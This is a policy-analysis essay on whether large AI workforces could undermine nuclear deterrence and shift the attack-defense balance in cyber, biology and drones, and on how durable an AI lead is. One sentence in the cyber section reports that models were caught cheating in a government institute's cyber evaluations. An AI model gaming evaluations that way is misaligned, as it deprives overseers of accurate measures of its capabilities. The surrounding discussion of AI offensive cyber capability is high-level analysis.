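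These figures don't support savings that large. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale predicts a tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s, which would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. His partial answer is that some components are expensive mainly because of development and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Even a tenfold saving would only cut the price of his interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. His example depends on a hundredfold saving and on a rival that has no AI workers to make its missiles and decoys cheaper.

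A state facing a strong missile defense could also deliver its weapons some other way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans and strike coastal targets. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. He notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. AI workers might help border guards find such devices, but a leader planning a first strike would need to know that the guards had found every one.

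### Cutting the chain of command

The United States runs its nuclear forces through more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect missile launches, radars, command posts and communication links. An attacker might try to disable enough of them that the order to retaliate never arrives. This plan would need less new hardware than any other. AI workers could search the control software for faults and write programs that blind the warning sensors or delay the president's orders. A shared flaw is also most likely to matter in these systems, because many weapons may depend on the same link.

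The attacker would have trouble finding out whether its programs worked. It couldn't try them on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of an attack. It could build a model of the network, but the model would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The attacker would also have to stay hidden inside the network until the day of the strike. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and the hardest to assess.

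Defenders can air-gap these systems, which means physically separating them from outside networks, and run different software on the backups. They can also confirm orders with printed tables of random codes. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may tell him to retaliate.

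Cutting communications would also leave the weapons intact. As Fearon notes, the victim could eventually restore its links, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. A cyberattack could therefore give the attacker more time for a physical strike but not replace one. An attacker that would otherwise have to destroy every submarine and missile truck within minutes might have half a day.

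### Worriers and skeptics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, expects AI to defeat all these obstacles. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), he claims that superintelligent systems will use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes the fear that a rival will become dominant. That fear is much better founded if AI can overcome nuclear retaliation, since a state that can still destroy its rival's cities keeps a good deal of bargaining power.

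Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether Aschenbrenner is right. They point out that nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple machines, and that the weapons themselves are not connected to any network, so nobody can hack them directly. They say the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underestimate how much AI could change things, and the second most common is to imagine that it can do anything.

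Fearon calls the second mistake "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If analysts can assign an AI any power that the laws of physics allow, no defense will ever be good enough. He therefore asks what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict a general's route of attack if he chose it by tossing a coin in private. It also could not calculate reliable odds for a complicated event that has never happened and that nobody can rehearse.

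A first strike requires thousands of steps to go right on the first attempt, and no real-world test is possible. Suppose an AI reports a 99.95% probability of destroying each launcher. It might be correct, but the president would have no good way to tell whether the true figure was 99%, which would mean a 63% chance of retaliation. This is the strongest skeptical argument, because more intelligence does not remove the need for evidence. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon cites, goes further and argues that combining sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike may be too hard for any possible computer. Winter-Levy says he isn't sure he would go that far.

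One reply is that a first strike doesn't have to be perfect. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer can hit the United States. Its supporters think losing twenty cities would be far worse than losing two. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, reducing deaths in the target country from millions to perhaps tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to attack. Most academic theorists answer that the result would be devastating if even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons got through. Winter-Levy treats this as a political question. Engineers can't determine how many cities a president would be willing to lose, and the answer probably depends on what else the president expects to lose by waiting.

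The argument that AI could undermine deterrence is stronger when it concerns speed, because nearly all the countermeasures take time. If AI progress gives one state a new capability faster than its rival can adapt, a first strike will be more likely to work until the rival catches up. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could change their conclusion, but they expect politics and bureaucracy to slow the attacker too, since armed forces need time to test systems and rewrite plans. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. That precedent is reassuring, although American leaders had few bombs and did not believe that their rival was about to acquire a large workforce of expert-level AIs.

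The danger also depends on whether the defender has its own AI workers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that even a large American lead would probably not overcome China's deterrent. China has only about 600 warheads, but it could use its own AI to improve its defenses and develop new weapons while Washington was still unsure that an attack would succeed. Russia has far more warheads but almost no AI industry, so its nuclear arsenal might only give it time that it couldn't use. Smaller nuclear powers would be even more vulnerable. This is fairly encouraging for two states that both have AI workforces, because American AI workers would have to find every Chinese weapon, while Chinese ones would only have to keep a few safe, which is easier even for a workforce one-seventh the size.

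The case that AI could undo nuclear deterrence is weaker for an expert-level workforce than for a superintelligence, because the workforce would still have to wait for factories and shipyards, and a rival would see much of the construction. Image analysis and hacking need little construction, so a large AI workforce might make a rival's mobile missiles and command links more vulnerable before it could do much about submarines. That would give the rival reason to worry, though it would not be enough for a splendid first strike, which would destroy the rival's ability to retaliate.

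### What fear alone could do

A government that fears for its deterrent may act dangerously even if the deterrent is safe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can do. The most extreme reaction would be to strike first, but there are less extreme ones, and states have tried most of them.

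The simplest response is to build more weapons. Fearon thinks that American missile defenses, and Washington's withdrawal from the treaty limiting them, contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and the United States, China and Russia are all looking to expand or modernize their arsenals, as Daryl Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. More launchers make a first strike harder, but if the rival responds with more missiles and satellites, both sides spend heavily for roughly the same security and trust each other less.

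Another reaction is launch on warning, a policy of firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. An attacker gains little by destroying launchers that are already empty. But a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this to be a false alarm and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Under a stricter launch-on-warning policy, or with a less skeptical officer, the same error could have killed millions of people.

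A state that fears for its leaders or communications may also let local commanders launch without further orders, which strategists call pre-delegation. Goldstein and Salib give the example of the United States, where only the president can order a nuclear launch. If AI-guided drones made assassination easy, the government might decide that relying on one person was too risky and let more people order a launch. A state could go further and build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps sending it a signal to wait.

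The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national command. According to Horowitz, most accounts suggest it would have handed authority to local commanders after detecting an attack and getting no answer from the General Staff, and experts still disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed. Either version would make an attack on the leadership less useful and an accidental war more likely.

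If a new policy raised the annual chance of an accidental launch by half a percentage point, the added risk over 30 years would be about 14%. Nobody knows the real increase, but a government could easily accept a risk of that size to guard against a first strike that its rival was never able to carry out.

Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike forces to be cautious about giving AI a role in nuclear decisions, and states that feel vulnerable to take more chances. This would help explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for giving AI such a role, while Russia has explored uncrewed nuclear weapons. By the same logic, North Korea and Pakistan might be tempted to take similar risks. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test his theory yet. If he is right, a rival that feels less secure because of another state's AI workforce may also trust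 its own AI too much.

Engineers would have to train an early-warning program on simulations, because there are no records of real nuclear attacks it could learn from. Operators might then trust the program more than they should. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a set of instruments. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to mention, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

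There is also a case for using AI here. Armed forces want their weapons to work and their commanders to remain in control, so they have good reasons to test such programs thoroughly. A program that recognized a real launch sooner could also give a president more time to think. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people overrate a new technology, and to decline as operators learn what it can and can't do. But the danger might not decline if AI improves so quickly that operators never get enough practice with any one version.

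The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But Kimball reports that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are all working to add AI tools to nuclear command, and that states have no agreed definition of human control. Under these promises, a president with six minutes to accept or reject a program's recommendation would count as a human in the loop, as would one with an hour and a second source of information.

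## Whether more expert labor favors attack or defense

Amodei warned Patel about what would follow if attack were easier than defense, but he didn't argue that attack will be easier.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to take territory to what the defender has spent on its forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, defense has a large advantage. No single ratio will describe conflict between states with AI workers, because breaking into a network, spreading a disease and sinking a ship are different contests.

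Many theorists believe that an advantage for attackers makes rivals more afraid of each other and more inclined to strike early, but the relationship may be less simple. In the formal model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because small forces are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and any war will be large. A very large attack advantage makes war likely, but the war is short and does fairly little damage. That result offers little reassurance if Amodei is right to fear wars that would destroy everything.

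### When both sides add effort

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why the balance between two rivals might shift even if each gained ten times as many experts.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of an invasion across a front with ten points, each with room for one division, where an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. If each side has one division, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its division evenly, with a tenth at each point. The attacker sends its whole division to one point, loses a fifth of it, and gets the other 0.8 through. With three divisions each, the attacker can hit three points at once and get a total of 1.2 divisions through. With five each, the defender has half a division at every point, which is enough to stop a full one. Adding troops to both sides therefore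 helps the attacker at first, because it can exploit more gaps, and later helps the defender, because it can fill them. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of the cost, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

Attackers on software look for "zero-days", flaws that a program's makers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *q*. On average, the attacker finds 100*q* flaws and the defender misses a fraction 1 − *q* of those, so 100*q*(1 − *q*) flaws are known only to the attacker. That number is 9 when *q* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 again when it is 0.9. If both sides search more, the attacker benefits until each side finds half the flaws, and the defender benefits after that.

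This is a count of flaws, but an attacker may need only one. When *q* is 0.9, the attacker is almost certain to have at least one that the defender missed. The chance is still 63% when *q* is 0.99, and about 10% when it is 0.999. Defenders can lower the attacker's chances by building in layers. An attacker who had to get through three such programs in turn would succeed 25% of the time when *q* is 0.99. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four separate zero-days in Windows.

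### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

The calculation also assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems often leave software unrepaired for years or even decades. Some can't stop their machines to install an update. Others depend on a supplier that has gone out of business, or on equipment that works only with the old version.

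If operators install a fraction *p* of the available fixes in time, the attacker has 100*q*(1 − *pq*) usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if operators install every fix | If they install half | If they install none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 90 |

If operators install half the fixes or fewer, better searching by both sides never favors the defender. If they install 80%, further improvement favors the defender once each side finds more than about 62% of the flaws, but 20% of the flaws remain usable even if both sides find them all. AI workers could help defenders by rewriting old programs or testing updates faster, but they couldn't replace a controller in a running power station unless someone shut the station down.

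A government may also leave a flaw unfixed so that its own hackers can use it. If it keeps one in ten of its discoveries secret when *q* is 0.9, the number of flaws its rival can use rises from 9 to 17. Two governments with large AI workforces would face this choice constantly, since their countries run much of the same software.

The simple model leaves out some of the defender's advantages. For example, a software company can search its program for flaws before releasing it. If it does this once, with the same probability *q* of finding each flaw, and both sides then search the released version, the attacker has 100*q*(1 − *q*)² private flaws. That is about 8 when *q* is 0.1, 12.5 when it is 0.5, and less than 1 when it is 0.9. More searching now favors the defender once each search finds just a third of the flaws. However, this assumes that the second search can find flaws the first one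 missed, which a copy of the same model might not do.

Two sides using similar tools may also find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors the defender, who can fix the flaws that both sides know about. If the two sides' discoveries had a correlation of 0.6, the number of flaws known only to the attacker would fall from 25 to 10. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and AI workers will write a lot of new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favor defense decisively only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

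### Attack skills in 2026

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested more than 30 advanced systems for dangerous abilities. Its cyber tests include short puzzles and "ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long series of steps by itself. One range has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles; no model could solve any of them before April 2025. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's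 GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, so two rival companies had reached roughly the same level within weeks of each other.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say exactly how good these two models are, because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks and it has only six tasks longer than eight hours. AISI has also caught models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to be careful with the scores.

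OpenAI's risk classifications are consistent with this. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, treated the model's cyber abilities as "High" as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level up, "Critical". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

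The tests show that the attacker's *q* is rising, but not whether the defender's is rising as fast or whether either has passed one half, so none of this establishes that attack is winning. AISI's ranges also have no defenders watching the network, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that nobody knows how either model would do against a well-defended system.

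If two teams search the same program independently, the fraction of one team's flaws that the other also found estimates *q*. If each team finds 50 flaws and 5 are in common, each has probably found about a tenth of the total. If 25 are in common, each has probably found about half. The best study that Garfinkel and Dafoe could cite in 2019 suggested, though not conclusively, that people rarely find flaws that others have already found, which would put human searchers near the bottom of the curve. A similar study of AI searchers would be more useful for judging the balance between attack and defense than another record score on an attack test, although similar models would find more of the same flaws, making the estimate of *q* too high.

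### AI on the defender's side

There is less evidence on defense, and it is less systematic. In July 2026 AISI used several advanced models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and each found something worth fixing. AISI also says that defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding flaws. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to repel an intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

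These cases show that AI helps defenders, but they don't provide a trend to compare with AISI's figures for attack. They also give little information about how long it takes to install a fix, which matters more for old equipment than discovering the flaw. Large defensive projects can be slow even when the technology is available. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is building an AI-powered national cyber defense that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. If AISI's February trend lasted that long, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete would double about a dozen times before the system was ready.

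Nobody knows whether AI currently favors attack or defense for software that companies update often, such as web browsers, whose makers can send a fix to most users within days. Attack probably has the advantage against power grids, water systems and other equipment that operators rarely update, and more expert labor on both sides would increase that advantage.

### Two cyber workforces

If both sides had equal AI workforces, neither would be ahead, but each could still get into the other's program. When *q* is 0.5 on both sides, each has 25 ways in. That is close to the situation Amodei described, in which either side could do great harm.

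Rapid progress would reduce crisis stability. Suppose each side's chance of finding a given flaw rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The defender would then find four-fifths of the flaws it had missed, so only 5 of the attacker's original 25 would still work. An attacker who expects this has a reason to use them before the defender finds them.

The American and Chinese AI workforces are unlikely to be equal in number or quality. American chips may be able to run about seven AI workers for every one run on Chinese chips. A joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model completed a 32-step simulated network attack in one of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder reports that on a separate set of 41 tasks, the leading American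 models fully exploited the target in 20 and Kimi K3 in none.

In an earlier comparison, AISI found a smaller gap: two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the leaders would be able to complete tasks about two to three times as long. The gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year, but AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. China's government may also have better models than the ones Chinese companies publish.

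The flaw model gives a rough idea of how a difference in workforce size could matter. Suppose each country relies on its own program with 100 flaws, and one unit of effort finds a tenth of the flaws that remain. China can devote one unit to searching each program, and the United States seven. American attackers would then have about 47 flaws that Chinese defenders had missed, and Chinese attackers would have about 5 that Americans had missed. If both countries increased their effort tenfold, the American attackers would still have 35 and the Chinese attackers almost none. The country with the larger workforce becomes safe long before the other does, so growth on both sides could increase China's fear of attack while making the United States more secure.

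Shared software would reduce this difference. When an American company fixes a flaw in a program that both countries use, Chinese users can install the fix too. Washington could help keep the balance stable by letting its AI workers repair such programs openly, but it would lose some of its own ways into Chinese networks.

### Biology

Biology is harder for the defender because someone still has to test a new vaccine or drug, manufacture it and get it to patients. Moderna finalized the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorize the vaccine until December. Even if AI workers had produced the design instantly, they would have saved less than a week. They could save more time by helping to run trials, plan factories and review applications, but Amodei expects AI-designed drugs to overload the approval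 process.

Meanwhile the disease spreads. If infections double every five days, a 50-day delay means about a thousand times as many cases. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that attackers have a strong advantage, since a pathogen copies itself and cures take a long time to develop. AI also makes the attacker's work easier. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

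Hendrycks and colleagues make their argument in a discussion of terrorism, and it applies less well to two states. A terrorist group may not care whom a disease kills, but a state has to expect a contagious disease to spread back across its own borders. It could vaccinate its population first, but its rival would probably notice it making and distributing hundreds of millions of doses. A state also has cities and leaders that its victim can threaten with nuclear weapons.

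The argument that attackers have the advantage in biology therefore rests mostly on reasoning about delays and on experience with natural epidemics. It is fairly persuasive, but no one has measured the balance with AI on both sides. Equal numbers of AI workers wouldn't make the two sides even, because the defender would still have to wait for factories and clinics. The most useful preparations are physical and work against many diseases, such as better air filters, stocks of protective masks and spare vaccine factories. AI workers could plan them, but a government would have to pay for them before an attack.

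### Drones and missiles

For weapons that both sides build in large numbers, expert labor affects quality more than quantity. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model of missiles fired at a ship. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. If ten missiles arrive, about two get through. If a thousand arrive and the ship has a thousand interceptors, about 200 do. Building more on both sides favors the attacker at every level, because interceptors would interfere with each other long before they were packed densely enough to block every missile.

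Better engineering could change the result. If AI workers raised the interceptors' accuracy to 95%, only 50 of the thousand missiles would get through. Meanwhile, the attacker's AI workers would be trying to lower that accuracy, so if the two workforces were equal, their design improvements could largely cancel out. The number of missiles and interceptors would still depend on factories.

Drones might behave differently, because a defending drone can hover near its target, coordinate with others and destroy several attackers one after another. Enough of them might fill the air around a ship so completely that adding more drones on both sides would eventually favor defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain". They wrote before Russia and Ukraine began building drones by the million, but that war has not settled the question, because much of the defense against drones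 comes from guns, jammers and nets rather than other drones.

Hendrycks and colleagues class designing military drones as a well-defined technical problem. They consider securing the drones' supply chains much harder, because that work has no clear end and each solution can create new difficulties. AI workers are better suited to the technical problem. Suppose one country's AI designs drones that each destroy two enemy drones before being lost, but the country has only 100,000 of them and its rival has a million. The rival would lose 200,000 drones and have 800,000 left.

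Expertise would matter more if it also made factories much more productive, though the new machinery would still take time to build and install. Until then, it will remain uncertain whether drones favor attack or defense, and a lead in AI workers will be a poor predictor of who would win. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it might well have more drones than a rival with more AI workers.

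## How long a lead lasts and whether it becomes decisive

AI workers can also do AI research, and most people who expect a decisive strategic advantage think it would begin there. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress no longer has to wait for human experts. A country slightly ahead has slightly better AI researchers, so its AI improves faster and its lead grows. It then uses its AI to develop cyberweapons, drone swarms and missile defenses, along with automated factories to produce them. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programs so that nobody can challenge it again.

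Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Anthropic made a similar prediction about companies in a pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues cite. It wrote that the firms with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. For either prediction to come true, the gap has to grow, and the leader has to turn it into weapons or wealth before the follower catches up.

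### When a gap grows

Fast progress alone does not widen the relative gap between two countries. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months in both countries, and one country is four months behind, so its AI can complete tasks half as long as the leader's. A year later, both have improved eightfold and the ratio is still two. The relative gap widens only if the leader's growth rate rises above the follower's.

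AI research done by AI could widen a lead. Suppose the leader has just built AI that is good enough to do research, which cuts the doubling time from four months to one, and the follower needs four more months to build it. In those four months the leader doubles four times and the follower once, so the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16. How the gap changes after that depends on whether the follower speeds up too and how long the fast period lasts.

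| After the leader's AI can do research | Ratio at that moment | 4 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country speeds up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both speed up on reaching that level | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Both speed up, but only for four doublings | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 2 | 16 | 1,024 |

If both countries speed up for good, the follower still ends up four months behind, but that lag means a much larger gap in capability than before. If the fast period ends after four doublings, perhaps because AI workers have used up the easy improvements, the follower returns to its old position relative to the leader. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's keeps growing only if something, which could be a shortage of chips, stops the follower from speeding up when its own AI reaches the same level. These ratios only describe performance on some task, however,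 and AI that can do tasks sixteen times as long doesn't give a country sixteen times the military power.

### Whether AI progress now feeds itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning it would keep accelerating even if the numbers of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Better AI finds better algorithms, which improve the next AI. But good ideas also get harder to find, so the acceleration fades unless this feedback is strong enough.

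The test multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed one. The first is the return on research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing power for the same result. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The second is how much better algorithms improve AI, measured on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests on which GPT-5 has 150 points. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. There is hardly any data on the third number, how much one extra point helps research. To reach the threshold, each new point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

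Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Studies had found no clear benefit as of February 2025, and the company's models gained 16 points between then and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

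Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return on research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the engineers' 9% would pass. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration a very loose first draft and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

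Developers' other figures also rise steeply, but most of them measure effort instead of results. Cunningham and colleagues cite two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. At OpenAI, the median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced.

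Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its Capabilities Index have risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If AI progress were speeding up, the scores should curve upward, so this is fairly good evidence that no runaway acceleration has begun. But Epoch's range of uncertainty for a single model is about ten points wide, so a recent change might not show yet.

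An acceleration might also be short, because steps that AI workers can't improve hold back the rest, as physical tests do in a weapons program. If training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, eliminating one process's share only halves the total. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots in an orchard that pick the low-hanging fruit. With limits like these, the acceleration would be temporary and the old ratio would return. AI workers might also speed up only the work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. The leader would then have much better algorithms but not necessarily better weapons.

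### How followers catch up

AI companies have rarely kept an advance to themselves for long. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a cycle in which one lab pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Knowing that something is possible also lets a follower skip many of the leader's failed experiments.

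Followers can also use distillation, which means asking the leader's model many questions and training their own model to give similar answers. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Chinese laboratories have set up thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this with American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping them, but OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Distillation works only on models the follower can use. A government that kept its best AI workers secret would be much less exposed, but it would give up the revenue from selling them.

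Theft would be faster still, since a model's weights are files and anyone who copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would keep out a determined major state. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, considers it almost certain that China will keep using economic espionage and recruiting foreign talent. But China would still need chips to run a stolen model, and with a seventh of America's, it could run only a seventh as many copies. The United States might also have a better model by the time the stolen one was working.

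Measured lags between leading and trailing AI models are months long. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its estimate the previous October was three months. For cyber skills alone, it put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. It also found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

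These figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a newsletter article, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which is harder to estimate and may be longer. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 points in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Within days, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. At 14 points a year, gaining those 8 points would take nearly seven months.

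Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. But a small difference in scores near the top of a test can represent months of work, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. On the other hand, Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, so comparisons that use open-weight models may make China look further behind than it is. None of these measurements shows the leading firms of 2025 moving out of reach, which Anthropic's pitch predicted would happen in later cycles, but those cycles have barely begun.

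### Chips and export controls

Chips are probably the leader's most durable advantage, because they have to be manufactured and shipped, while ideas leak easily. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses for sales to China of chips above a set performance level and of the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, because their makers use American technology. China has trouble producing substitutes because it has no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to generate tokens quickly.

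In its 2028 paper, Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Anthropic puts the present American lead at several months or more, and argues that stricter controls, together with a crackdown on distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. But the Huawei figures compare two companies and leave out the American chips that China buys, smuggles or rents.

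Independent estimates of the national gap are smaller but still large. Epoch AI's records of chip supply imply a ratio of about seven to one. The gap between individual companies can be wider. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, though those two are much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance.

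The figure of 6.5 points from Cunningham and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how many months of lead an advantage in chips is worth. If both countries have equally good algorithms and use the same share of their chips for training, a sevenfold advantage in computing power would be worth about 13 points, or 11 months at the recent pace. An elevenfold advantage would be worth about 13 months, and a lead of 24 months would require about 75 times as much computing power. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but the upper end would require either an almost complete cutoff or a lead in algorithms as well. China's average lag of seven months suggests that copying and good engineering already make up for part of its shortage.

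Anthropic expects the advantage to compound, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. This has some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They also discuss evidence that new algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. If that continues, a country short of chips will gain less even from algorithms it steals. But it may not continue, because researchers look for ideas that suit the chips they expect to have, and a shortage gives Chinese engineers a reason to look for ideas that work with fewer chips.

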